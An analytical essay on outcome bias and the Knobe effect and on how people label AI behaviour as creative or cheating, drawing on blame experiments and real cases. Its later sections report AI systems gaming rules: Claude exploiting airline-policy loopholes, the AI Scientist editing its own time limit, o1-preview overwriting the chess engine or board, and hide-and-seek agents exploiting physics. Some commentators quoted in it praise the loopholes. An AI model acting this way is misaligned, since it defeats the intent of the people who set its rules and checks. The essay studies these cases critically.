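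If the bias is real, it affects how people prepare for the next surprise as well as how they judge the last one. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". For example, an engineer who is sure she would have predicted the last exploit has little reason to look hard for another.

### From a flood to blame

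Kneer and Skoczen studied how the outcome of an action affects blame. In their main story, Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In the neutral ending, the river stays low and the workers are happy with their kitchens. In the harmful ending, an unforeseen downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

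Each of 169 participants read one ending. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been objectively more likely (d = 0.66) and agreed less that Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect a dry year (0.78). They also thought her more negligent (0.61), blamed her more (0.70) and wanted a much harsher punishment (1.18).

These judgments could be connected in several ways. A harmful ending might make people blame her directly, or it might make the flood seem more predictable, so that ignoring the risk seems more careless. Kneer and Skoczen tried to separate these routes with a mediation analysis. In the simplest case, with one judgment standing between the ending and blame, the calculation is

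total effect = (a × b) + direct effect.

Here a is how much the ending changes the intermediate judgment, and b is how much blame rises with each point of that judgment among people who read the same ending. Suppose the deaths raise perceived probability by 1.2 points, and each of those points goes with 0.5 points more blame. Then 0.6 points of blame pass through probability. If the deaths raise blame by 1 point in total, the other 0.4 is the direct effect. (These numbers are invented.)

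With two intermediate judgments the effect can pass through one and then the other, and this is what Kneer and Skoczen found for blame:

1. The deaths make people think that Ms. Russel had weaker reasons to expect a dry year.
2. People who think her reasons were weaker are more likely to say that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which is what negligence means here.
3. People who think her more negligent blame her more.

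Some of the effect passed from the first judgment to blame without going through negligence. Once the analysis accounted for both judgments, the remaining direct effect on blame was too small to distinguish from chance. For punishment, by contrast, only about a third of the effect passed through the intermediate judgments, and the rest was direct.

A mediation analysis can't establish the order in which people form these judgments. Someone might be horrified by the deaths, decide that Ms. Russel is to blame and only then conclude that the flood was predictable. Changing how predictable the flood seems gives better evidence. When an expert witness in the story put the chance of a flood at 5%, the ending no longer had a statistically significant effect on perceived probability or negligence, and its effect on blame fell to 0.38. So perceived predictability probably explains much of the ending's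 effect on blame, but the ending seems to affect blame in some other way too.

### Seeing both endings side by side

These results don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because people may think, on reflection, that a farmer whose workers drowned really was more negligent than an equally careless farmer who got lucky. Kneer and Skoczen tested this by showing 84 people both endings together, with the lucky farmer renamed Ms. Miller, so that they could see that both farmers knew and did the same things. People should still rate the farmers differently if they believe that negligence depends on results, but the gap should shrink if they would reject that idea once they noticed it.

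| Judgment | d when each person sees one ending | d when each person sees both |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The gap in objective probability almost disappeared, and about four in five people rated the two farmers as equally negligent. More than 60% blamed the farmers equally, but the average gap in blame was still medium-sized and statistically significant. The paper's closing discussion, however, calls that gap nonsignificant. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, 86% blamed the lucky and unlucky drivers equally.

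When Kneer and Skoczen's participants compared the same pairs of stories, about half gave different punishments where they thought a difference was appropriate. Only 49% gave the two farmers the same punishment, and only 48% did so for the two drivers. This suggests that people who see both endings aren't just trying to look consistent, though Baron and Hershey's students repeated their earlier ratings from memory, which gives some support to that explanation.

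Fischhoff and Beyth's urn illustrates a better objection. Someone who sees only the flood has some evidence that the river floods often, while someone who sees both endings has one flood and one dry year, and can apply that mixed evidence to both farmers. Perfectly rational judges would therefore also show a gap when each sees one ending, and no gap when they see both. The shrinking gap is good evidence that people don't think probability or negligence depends on results as such, but it can't show that everything they inferred from the flood was unreasonable. People's answers about Ms. Russel's reasons are harder to excuse, because a downpour that nobody foresaw can't have changed what she knew beforehand.

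Punishment differs because it serves purposes besides reflecting how badly someone behaved. Kneer and Skoczen mention deterring other people and keeping offenders from doing more harm. Baron and Hershey add that punishing worse consequences more severely may set a clearer precedent, even when everyone knows what the offender was thinking. A person can consistently hold that two farmers were equally careless and that only one of them should go to prison. But the difference in punishment fell by almost half when people compared the cases instead of seeing only one, so they don't seem to endorse all of it, and some of it is probably an error too.

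### Harm that someone foresaw

Calling something cheating often suggests that it was deliberate, and a bad effect can also influence whether people think it was. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a pair of stories about a company chairman. In one, a vice president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. They start the program, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the program helps the environment. Of the people who read the first story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally.

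The chairman cases don't show outcome bias in the strict sense, because the chairman knows about the side effect before he decides, while the surgeon doesn't know whether his patient will live. The two chairmen therefore knowingly do different things. They are equally indifferent to the side effect, though, and the puzzle is why people treat that indifference as intention in only one case.

Some psychologists, including Mark Alicke, think the desire to blame the chairman distorts people's view of his mind. People dislike him, and calling his act intentional justifies the dislike. The philosopher Richard Holton has an explanation that is more charitable to them. On his account, you break a norm intentionally if you do it knowingly, but you follow a norm intentionally only if it guides you. The chairman who helps the environment isn't guided by any concern for it, so he gets no credit.

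Knobe later tested a story in which breaking a rule is not bad. A businessman in Nazi Germany changes his company to increase profit, knowing that the changes will violate a law designed to identify people for the concentration camps. Most readers said that he violated the law intentionally, though they presumably approved of the violation. When the changes instead complied with the law, readers were much less likely to say that he fulfilled it intentionally. Sensitivity to norms explains this difference better than a simple wish to condemn, at least for the word "intentionally". If "cheating" works the same way, people may apply it to a system that breaks an explicit rule even when they are glad that it did.

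### Broken rules and harmful ideas

Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman tested cases closer to cheating in *No Harm, No Foul*, a set of studies on how results affect ethical judgment. In one pair of stories, two drug researchers are short of data. The first puts back four patients he had excluded on technicalities, and his drug later kills people. The second makes up four data points, and his drug turns out to be safe and effective. People thought inventing data was worse when they didn't know the endings, but were harsher on the researcher whose drug killed people when they did.

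If that finding is right, a good result can make fabrication look better than a much milder breach. The finding should be treated with caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The general finding doesn't depend on her work, since Kneer and Skoczen found in their own data that results affect moral judgment.

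Psychologists use the term "malevolent creativity" for original ideas that are meant to hurt someone, such as a new method of fraud. Ordinary people may not agree that a harmful idea can be creative. To test this, an experimenter would need pairs of ideas that are equally original and work equally well for the person who had them, with only one idea in each pair harming somebody or breaking a rule.

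She should also ask about originality and usefulness separately. If people call the harmful idea less useful, they may be counting the harm to its victims against it, which the standard definition of creativity allows. But harm doesn't make an idea more common, so if people also call it less original, their dislike has affected a judgment that should be independent of it.

### From surgeons to robot arms

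The bypass experiments apply most directly to AI designers, who also have to choose before they know the result. If two laboratories choose the same reward after the same checks, people will probably think better of the one whose robot did no damage. They will probably also think the other laboratory's accident was easier to predict.

The findings are much less certain to carry over to what people call the robot's solution. Judgments of cheating might follow the pattern for negligence, where the outcome's influence mostly disappears when people see two identical cases side by side. They might instead follow the pattern for punishment, with about half of people still preferring different labels. An experiment could test this by showing the same people both versions of the Lego story, with and without a use for upturned bricks.

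A rating can also change without changing the label. In both of the large bypass studies, the average rating stayed above zero when the patient died, so people on the whole still thought the decision was correct, just less clearly so. Baron and Hershey had chosen the 8% risk after pilot tests because it made the decision look difficult. A result that shifts ratings by a point on a seven-point scale could easily change the label of a borderline case from "ingenious" to "cheating", but it is much less likely to change the label of a clear one, such as a program that rewrites its own score.

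## Experiments on judging machines

Researchers have also run such experiments with a machine in place of the surgeon or farmer. People usually trust a machine's decision more after a success. But they don't reliably blame the machine more after a disaster, and in one experiment they blamed a robot less.

### Trust after success and failure

*Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) compared police officers who rely on their own experience with officers who rely on an algorithm. Each of 642 people in the UK read one of eight stories. In half of the stories, a sergeant stops and searches some suspicious men and finds either items for committing a crime or nothing. In the other half, an inspector sends extra officers to a crime hotspot, and the extra patrols either cut crime by 16% or make no difference.

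Hobson and colleagues combined the answers into scores that average about zero across all participants. Trust in the decision averaged 0.232 after a success and −0.232 after a failure, an effect size (d) of about 0.57. The gap between success and failure was similar whether officers used their experience (0.48) or the algorithm (0.44), and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The researchers had expected the result to matter more when an algorithm was involved.

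Success also made the decision seem fairer, again with no sign that the algorithm changed the effect. The paper's text gives average fairness scores of 1.07 after a success and −1.07 after a failure, but the scores for the eight separate stories average about 0.10 and −0.11. The decimal point in the printed figures therefore seems to be in the wrong place. The correct d is a little under 0.3, a small effect.

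Some of this may be reasonable. The trust questions were partly about whether the officer had dealt with the situation effectively, and finding something in a search is evidence of that. It is also weak evidence of fairness, since an officer who finds nothing is a little more likely to have acted on prejudice. The more serious limitation is that participants always rated the officer's decision, even when an algorithm had guided it. The experiment therefore shows that results affect how people judge someone who relies on a machine, but it gives only indirect evidence about how they judge the machine.

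In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 participants to rate their trust in an image recognition algorithm. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. Then, in each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the algorithm's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

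When a participant's first choice was right and the algorithm's recommendation was wrong, her trust in the algorithm fell by an average of 3.7 points if she kept her choice and 5.0 points if she switched to the wrong answer (d = 0.36). The algorithm had made the same kind of mistake in both cases, and she knew it. When the algorithm was right and her first choice was wrong, trust rose by 1.9 points if she took the advice and 1.6 if she didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

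This looks like outcome bias in fully informed judges, but the participants partly determined their own results by choosing whether to follow the advice. Those who switched may have already trusted the algorithm more, or been less sure of their memory, and so had more reason to feel let down. A cleaner test would assign the results at random.

### Blame after harm

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) uses a story set on another farm. Jarvis manages the potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In a dry season the pollution makes many people seriously ill, but in a rainy one the rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody suffers. Each of 513 Americans read one of the 12 resulting versions.

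When Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, people blamed the human and the company more if somebody fell ill, as expected from research on human decision-makers. When it did know, whether anybody fell ill made no significant difference to how much they blamed the human or the company. People blamed the robot less when somebody fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the "inverse outcome effect".

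This experiment provides only weak evidence for the reversal. If the outcome made no difference to how much people blame a robot that knew, chance would produce a gap this large 4.7% of the time. For a robot that didn't know, the figure is 7.8%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. With only about 43 people reading each version and many comparisons in the same experiment, either gap could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for the different kinds of agent, since chance would produce so large a difference less than 0.1% of the time. So the human pattern probably doesn't carry over to robots unchanged, but it is less certain that it reverses.

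Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that when a robot causes harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. If nobody has been hurt, people don't need to look, and they blame the robot as freely as they would blame anyone else. Stuart and Kneer also suggest that people blame in order to teach or deter, and that publicly unplugging one guilty robot wouldn't deter other robots. Whatever the cause, they worry that a robot that learns from human blame might receive milder criticism when it had done more damage.

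*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found the usual outcome bias in judgments of a medical AI. Its two experiments, with 406 and 538 participants, described a hospital whose AI system decides which emergency patients are critical. The AI classifies Taylor, who has symptoms of a heart attack, as non-critical, and she waits for eight hours. Then either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies. The larger experiment added versions with kidney failure and with an African American patient. People blamed the AI more when the patient died. Converted to Cohen's d, the effect was roughly 0.3 in one experiment and 0.4 in the other. The effect on blame for the hospital was larger, between 0.5 and 0.6.

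Participants may also have learned something about the decision from the death. A patient who dies of a heart attack was clearly critical, while one who goes home with a prescription may not have been. Lima and colleagues kept the classification the same in both endings, but it was more likely to be wrong in the one where the patient died. Some of the extra blame may be a fair response to a mistake that only the death revealed.

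Participants blamed a medical AI more after harm but a farm robot less, possibly because the two experiments asked different questions. Lima and colleagues had participants rate the AI, its developer and the hospital separately. Stuart and Kneer asked only about the robot, Jarvis, so participants who thought its makers were at fault could express this only by giving the robot a low rating, and they would have had more reason to do so when people were ill. Consistent with this, participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their answers blamed the AI less. Repeating the farm story with an extra question about the robot's manufacturer would test this explanation.

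Other participants rejected the question. One wrote that "blame cannot be assigned to software". Once Lima and colleagues accounted for such attitudes, they could no longer detect an effect of the patient's death on how much people blamed the AI. The death still affected how much people blamed the developer and the hospital.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes a study by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents that the victim either survived or didn't. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and they assigned more blame when the accident was more severe.

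How the human findings apply to AI therefore depends on whom people judge. A bad result will probably make people think worse of whoever built or used the system, but whether they will think worse of the system itself is much less certain. If the robot arm that flipped its Lego brick had injured someone, people might have talked less about a robot that cheated and more about engineers who specified the reward carelessly.

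### An innocent request and an illegal method

Most of these stories involve an ordinary decision that goes well or badly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses one much closer to specification gaming. Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning any crime. The AI decides that the most efficient way is to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

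Fifty people rated Brown and the AI on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80 against 42), more to blame (78 against 45) and better able to foresee what would happen (68 against 38). They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the AI (16 on average) and without Brown (38), so they thought the AI made more difference.

About 160 other people then each read one of three versions, in which Brown wants the money for a political campaign. The versions differ in who chooses the goal and who chooses the method. Each cell lists the AI's average first and Brown's second.

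| Version | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood of losses without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 | 22 / 24 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 | 19 / 41 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 | 29 / 48 |

The AI breaks into the same bank in all three versions, but people blame it much more when hacking was its own idea. It makes little difference whether the AI also chose the goal. This suggests people will be more likely to accuse a system of cheating if it discovered a shortcut than if somebody told it to take one, whatever the result.

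Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asks a human to generate money and the human decides to hack the bank. The human hacker received an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI hacker. In another experiment, they added a developer who had skipped security tests that might have predicted the problem. This lowered participants' ratings of Brown but left their ratings of the AI mostly unchanged. Participants thought the developer could foresee the losses at least as well as the AI that caused them.

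Every version ends with millions of dollars in losses, so the results can't show how the outcome affects people's judgments. People might blame the AI just as much if the bank recovered every dollar, or they might find the hack funny. The foreseeability ratings can't reveal hindsight bias either, because everyone who gave them already knew about the hack. The developer's high rating may be fair, since developers know more about their systems than users do, but people may also be exaggerating how predictable the hack was.

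### Loopholes

Unlike Brown's vague request, some requests have a fairly clear meaning that someone can evade by taking the words literally. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) builds on research by Bridgers et al. and Qian et al. into such evasions. In some of its scenarios, a language model has a supply of objects and is told to keep as many as possible, and a user asks for "some" of them. Giving away several is compliance, and giving away none is refusal. Giving away exactly one exploits a loophole, because one can count as "some" even though people who ask for some usually expect more.

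These scenarios test how language models behave, not how people judge that behavior, but the same division would help in an experiment on how people label it. A person who calls the loophole cheating may see it as a disguised refusal, while one who calls it clever may see it as a strange kind of compliance. Suppose a woman asks a household robot for some eggs to bake a cake, and the robot, which has instructions to save eggs, gives her one. In one ending, a neighbor happens to bring her two more and she bakes the cake. In the other, nobody does and she can't. The request and the robot's response are the same in both endings, so if people say "cheating" more often when there is no cake, the outcome has influenced their choice of word.

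An experimenter would have to make sure that the robot was evading the request. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audits tests for AI agents in airline and retail settings and lists 17 places where the policy is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case. The test's answer key follows one valid reading of the policy, so an agent that follows another valid one loses marks unfairly. If participants think that giving one egg is a valid reading of "some", they won't see a loophole, and their answers won't measure how people judge loopholes.

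The experiments described here measured trust, fairness and blame. None of them varied only the result of a machine's solution and asked people whether the solution was "creative" or "cheating". Those judgments are related to the ones measured but may not follow the same pattern. For example, a person can accuse a chess program of cheating without thinking it deserves blame.

### From one AI to all of them

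A story about one system can also change what people think of others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested this with a story about an assistant at work who has an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the software disrupts colleagues' work. In the other, the assistant downloads ordinary software and does the job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

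In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant. Those who read about the sabotage instead of the ordinary day judged that kind of assistant more harshly in general. The rating, where higher is worse, was 3.93 instead of 2.74 for chatbot assistants and 3.49 instead of 2.67 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant.

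In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally. When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was a human, it raised the rating of humans only from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, since a single case changed people's minds more about AIs than about humans. But after reading about an AI's sabotage, people still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

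People may have good reason to learn more from one AI than from one human. Suppose a woman has known 98 people, nine of whom betrayed her trust, and has used eight AI systems, none of which did. If she begins by treating every possible rate of betrayal as equally probable, as in Fischhoff and Beyth's example of the urn, she should expect the next person to betray her with probability

(9 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 10%,

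and the next AI system with probability

(0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 10%.

Now one more person and one AI system betray her. The same rule raises her estimate for people to 11/101, or about 11%, and her estimate for AI to 2/11, or about 18%. These numbers are invented. AI systems may also resemble one another more than people do, especially if they are copies of the same model, which would justify an even larger change in her estimate for AI.

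The calculation assumes that she came across the AI system by chance. A story she heard because it was shocking is much weaker evidence about AI systems in general, and an invented story like Ezal's is hardly evidence at all. Manoli and colleagues' participants still changed their ratings, at least during the survey. If famous anecdotes have the same effect, a few well-told cases of cheating could make people suspicious of systems that have never cheated.

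Other findings support this, though they concern failure more than immorality. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni et al., with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programs. People generalized from one AI's mistake to other AIs more than from one human's mistake to other humans.

It is less clear whether admirable stories have the opposite effect, because Manoli and colleagues compared a bad act only with a neutral one. The police experiment provides weak evidence that they might. Among people who read about an officer using an algorithm, support for police use of algorithms averaged 0.220 when the decision succeeded and −0.034 when it failed. When the officer had relied on experience, the outcome made no significant difference to that support. The difference between these two effects fell just short of the usual threshold for significance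 (p = 0.053), so a single success may improve people's opinion of the technology, but a larger study would be needed to be sure.

### Language models as judges

Language models now do some of the judging, so it matters whether they share the human tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher who wrote the stories about the chairman. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for it in several small, publicly available models in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer.

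The experiment used 80 short stories about people who know that an action will have a side effect and don't care. The side effect is harmful in half of the stories and helpful in the rest. In one story, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies. Each model rated how intentional the side effect was, from 0 to 10, and did this 283 times per story, with some randomness in its answers. The gap in the table is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

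| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after | Harmful, after | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the same stories had a gap of 3.15. The two larger fine-tuned models therefore showed a stronger Knobe effect than these people, though 22 is too few to give a precise human baseline.

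Fine-tuning may have revealed the asymmetry more than it created it. Before fine-tuning, the models gave middling ratings to both kinds of story, perhaps because they hadn't learned to answer this sort of question. Raimondi and colleagues think fine-tuning amplified a tendency the models had already picked up from human writing. They nearly eliminated the gap in the three models they tried by replacing the activity in a single layer of each fine-tuned model with activity from the original. The altered models did only about one percentage point worse on average across four general tests. These results don't settle whether the models had become fairer judges of intention or had just gone back to giving uninformative answers.

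The gap would matter to someone who uses an LLM judge to count how often AI systems misbehave deliberately. Suppose she counts a side effect as deliberate if the judge rates it above 7. Based on the averages in the table, all four fine-tuned models would rate a typical harmful case above 7 and a typical helpful case below it, even though the person in each story was equally indifferent. If the judges treated records of AI behavior the same way, her count would partly measure how much harm the systems did. She might then conclude that one system misbehaved deliberately more often than another when its side effects had only happened to be more harmful.

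Raimondi and colleagues didn't test that. Their stories were about people, and they asked about intention rather than cheating. A judge that shows the Knobe effect also may not show outcome bias. Toubia and colleagues' digital twins, for instance, approved of the bypass operation even when the patient died. An audit would probably use a much more capable model than any of these four, but a larger model may not show a smaller gap. Among the fine-tuned Gemma models, the gap grew from 3.08 in the smallest to 6.07 in the largest.

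## Cases where one behavior was both praised and called cheating

Without an experiment on how people apply these labels, the best evidence is real cases in which people called the same behavior both ingenious and cheating. In some cases, people disagreed even though they all knew the same facts, so new information can't explain the disagreement. In others, people praised the behavior, then withdrew the praise after someone found out how the solution worked. Changing the label is often right in those cases, although people who liked the result may have been slow to check it.

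### The airline ticket

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that can take actions, such as changing a booking, as well as answer questions. Anthropic tested it on τ2-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra. In the airline part, the model plays a customer service agent who must follow the airline's written policy when helping simulated passengers. Some passengers ask to change basic economy flights, which the policy forbids, so the model is supposed to refuse.

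Claude found a way to say yes. The policy also lets any passenger, including one in basic economy, change cabin while keeping the same flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the announcement of the model, reprints its reasoning about a man who wanted to fly two days later. The plan had two steps:

1. Upgrade him from basic economy to economy or business, which the policy allows.
2. Change his flights, which the policy allows for any ticket that isn't basic economy.

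The model noted that this would cost more money but concluded that it was "a legitimate path within the policy". The benchmark scored it as a failure. In its announcement, Anthropic called it "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it had failed because nobody had anticipated this way of helping. Anthropic added that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

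Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a technical document about the model's abilities and safety, describes the behavior less favorably. The company writes that Claude exploited loopholes to help customers even when this conflicted with "the apparent intent of those policies", and that the upgrade led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The card also praises the model's close reading of the policy and its empathy. When one simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking".

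The announcement leaves out two things that the card reports. Claude sometimes canceled the basic economy reservation instead and made a new booking for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". After an upgrade and a change of flights, it could also move the customer back down to a cheaper cabin.

Upgrading temporarily to change flights and canceling to rebook are both harder to defend than the plain upgrade. A passenger who upgrades has at least bought a ticket that allows changes. If he then goes back to basic economy, he keeps the new flight without keeping the better ticket. Most people would call canceling one flight and booking another a flight change. The announcement described only the plain upgrade, so its readers saw only the version that is easiest to defend.

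Even the plain upgrade is open to dispute. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* points out that the policy doesn't specify whether a ticket sold as basic economy still counts as basic economy after an upgrade. The benchmark's answer key is based on the reading that it does, so the flights can't be changed. On the other reading, the usual rules for the new cabin apply. The paper treats both readings as defensible. Like Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the second. It proposed "a two-step path" to a customer with a family emergency and then carried it out.

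A later version of the benchmark, τ³, now seems consistent with Claude's view. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes an airline task in which a basic economy ticket must be upgraded before the passenger can switch to a cheaper nonstop flight. In one attempt, the agent decides that the temporary cost of the upgrade exceeds the budget and transfers the passenger to a human. In another, it upgrades the ticket and then changes the flight, which saves more than the upgrade cost. The paper counts this second attempt as a success.

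When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one, Claude stopped using the loopholes. This is some evidence in Claude's favor, since a model that acted only to please the customer might have looked for another workaround. It doesn't settle what the old policy meant, because the new wording could have either clarified the old rule or added a new one.

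Reward hacking normally raises a score, but using these loopholes lowered Claude's. If Claude was gaming anything, it was the airline's policy rather than the test. Anthropic corrected the airline section, submitted the fixes to the benchmark's makers, and reported results for three of its models on both versions.

| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
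| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

A footnote elsewhere in the card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. The corrected test also fixed other errors in the tasks and the grading, so the model's 17.7-point gain shouldn't be read as the penalty for ingenuity alone. Opus 4.1, an older model, gained almost as much, so either it was using loopholes too or the other fixes account for a large part of the gain.

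Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the corrected test, because its new flagship was ten points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on that version and only level with it on the original. But the complaint about the test was fair, because the policy has two defensible readings, and Anthropic recommended against using the original airline section to compare any models.

Outside commentators leaned toward praise. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) called the upgrade a "legitimate loophole" and an example of the creative problem-solving that companies want. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* was more guarded and covered it under the heading "When creative reasoning looks like rule-bending".

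The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had read about both routes in the system card, and he still wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the model had behaved well. He called it "munchkining rather than reward hacking". In role-playing games, a munchkin is a player who takes every advantage the rules allow. He would expect a human agent to do the same, and human agents have done it for him. He would think differently if the airline had told the model to obey the spirit of its rules. Otherwise, he thinks an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule.

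Zvi also reports answers from several language models. Opus 4.5's answer described the decision as tough but leaned toward helping the customer. The answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 all favored the airline, Gemini's most firmly. The poll was informal, but it suggests that an LLM judge's verdict on a borderline case may depend on which model is used.

Outcome bias can't explain why Anthropic described the upgrade in two ways, because the result was the same in both documents. The difference was the audience. The announcement was for people who might pay for an agent that solves their customers' problems, while the system card was for people who want to know whether the model follows instructions. Both purposes existed before anyone ran the test, and a difference in purpose can justify two labels, but the choice of which facts to include is harder to excuse.

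It would be useful to know how people would have reacted to an unwelcome result. For example, an airline's policy might promise a hotel room to passengers whose flight it cancels. If a flight can't leave that night, the agent could list it as "delayed until tomorrow" and tell the passengers they don't qualify. This would also be a clever reading of the policy's wording that defeats its apparent purpose, but I doubt anyone would advertise it.

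It is reasonable to like the upgrade and dislike the missing hotel room, which leaves people sleeping at the airport. But "legitimate" is supposed to mean that the policy allows something, whoever benefits. Someone who calls the upgrade legitimate and the missing hotel room a cheat is letting the customer's happiness affect the label, unless they can point to a difference in the policies.

### Box surfing, time limits and chess

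The people who ran one experiment both praised a trick and called it cheating. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The main reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders, not on tool use. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

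The seekers responded by climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. It worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box along with it. Baker and colleagues present box surfing as a stage in the escalating contest between the teams that was their main result. OpenAI's blog post on the experiment also lists it among the ways agents exploited the environment.

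People see surfing as more of an exploit than climbing a ramp because of how the two methods work, even though both get the seekers over the wall. If the designers had let agents push only against the ground, surfing would have stopped, but the ramps would still have been useful. Whether this difference matters depends on the purpose. Surfing is still good evidence that competition leads to new strategies, but it wouldn't help someone train a physical robot, which can't push itself along in midair.

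*The AI Scientist* (2024), a paper from the Tokyo company Sakana AI by Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues, describes a system of language models that comes up with ideas for machine learning research, runs the experiments and writes the papers. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In a single sentence, Lu and colleagues call this creative but warn that getting around the experimenters' constraints has implications for safety.

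This case shows no sign of hindsight bias, because the time limit was in the code before the system tried to change it. The two labels are also compatible, since a solution can be original and still break a rule. But "creative" seems generous, because changing a limit is not a very original way to get around it.

Sometimes the praise comes as an analogy. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. Jack Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes replaced Stockfish in the game's script or overwrote the position on the board. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this cheating, but he also compares it to entrepreneurs who find legal gray areas and accountants who "creatively interpret the taxcode".

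The accountant is a good comparison for the airline ticket, where the model worked within the text of a policy and only the meaning was in doubt, but not for the chess game. To behave like o1-preview, an accountant would have to break into the tax office and change the numbers in its computer. People who agree on the facts, including the result, can still make a behavior sound better or worse by choosing what to compare it with.

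### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few people are skilled at writing them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system uses language models to translate an operation from PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, into a kernel. An evolutionary search then asks the models for new versions, discards any that fail a correctness test, and shows the models some of the surviving kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round.

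Sakana AI said that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch, but those were the most impressive cases. The median speedup was 1.34 times across the 250 tasks, and 1.52 times across the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch.

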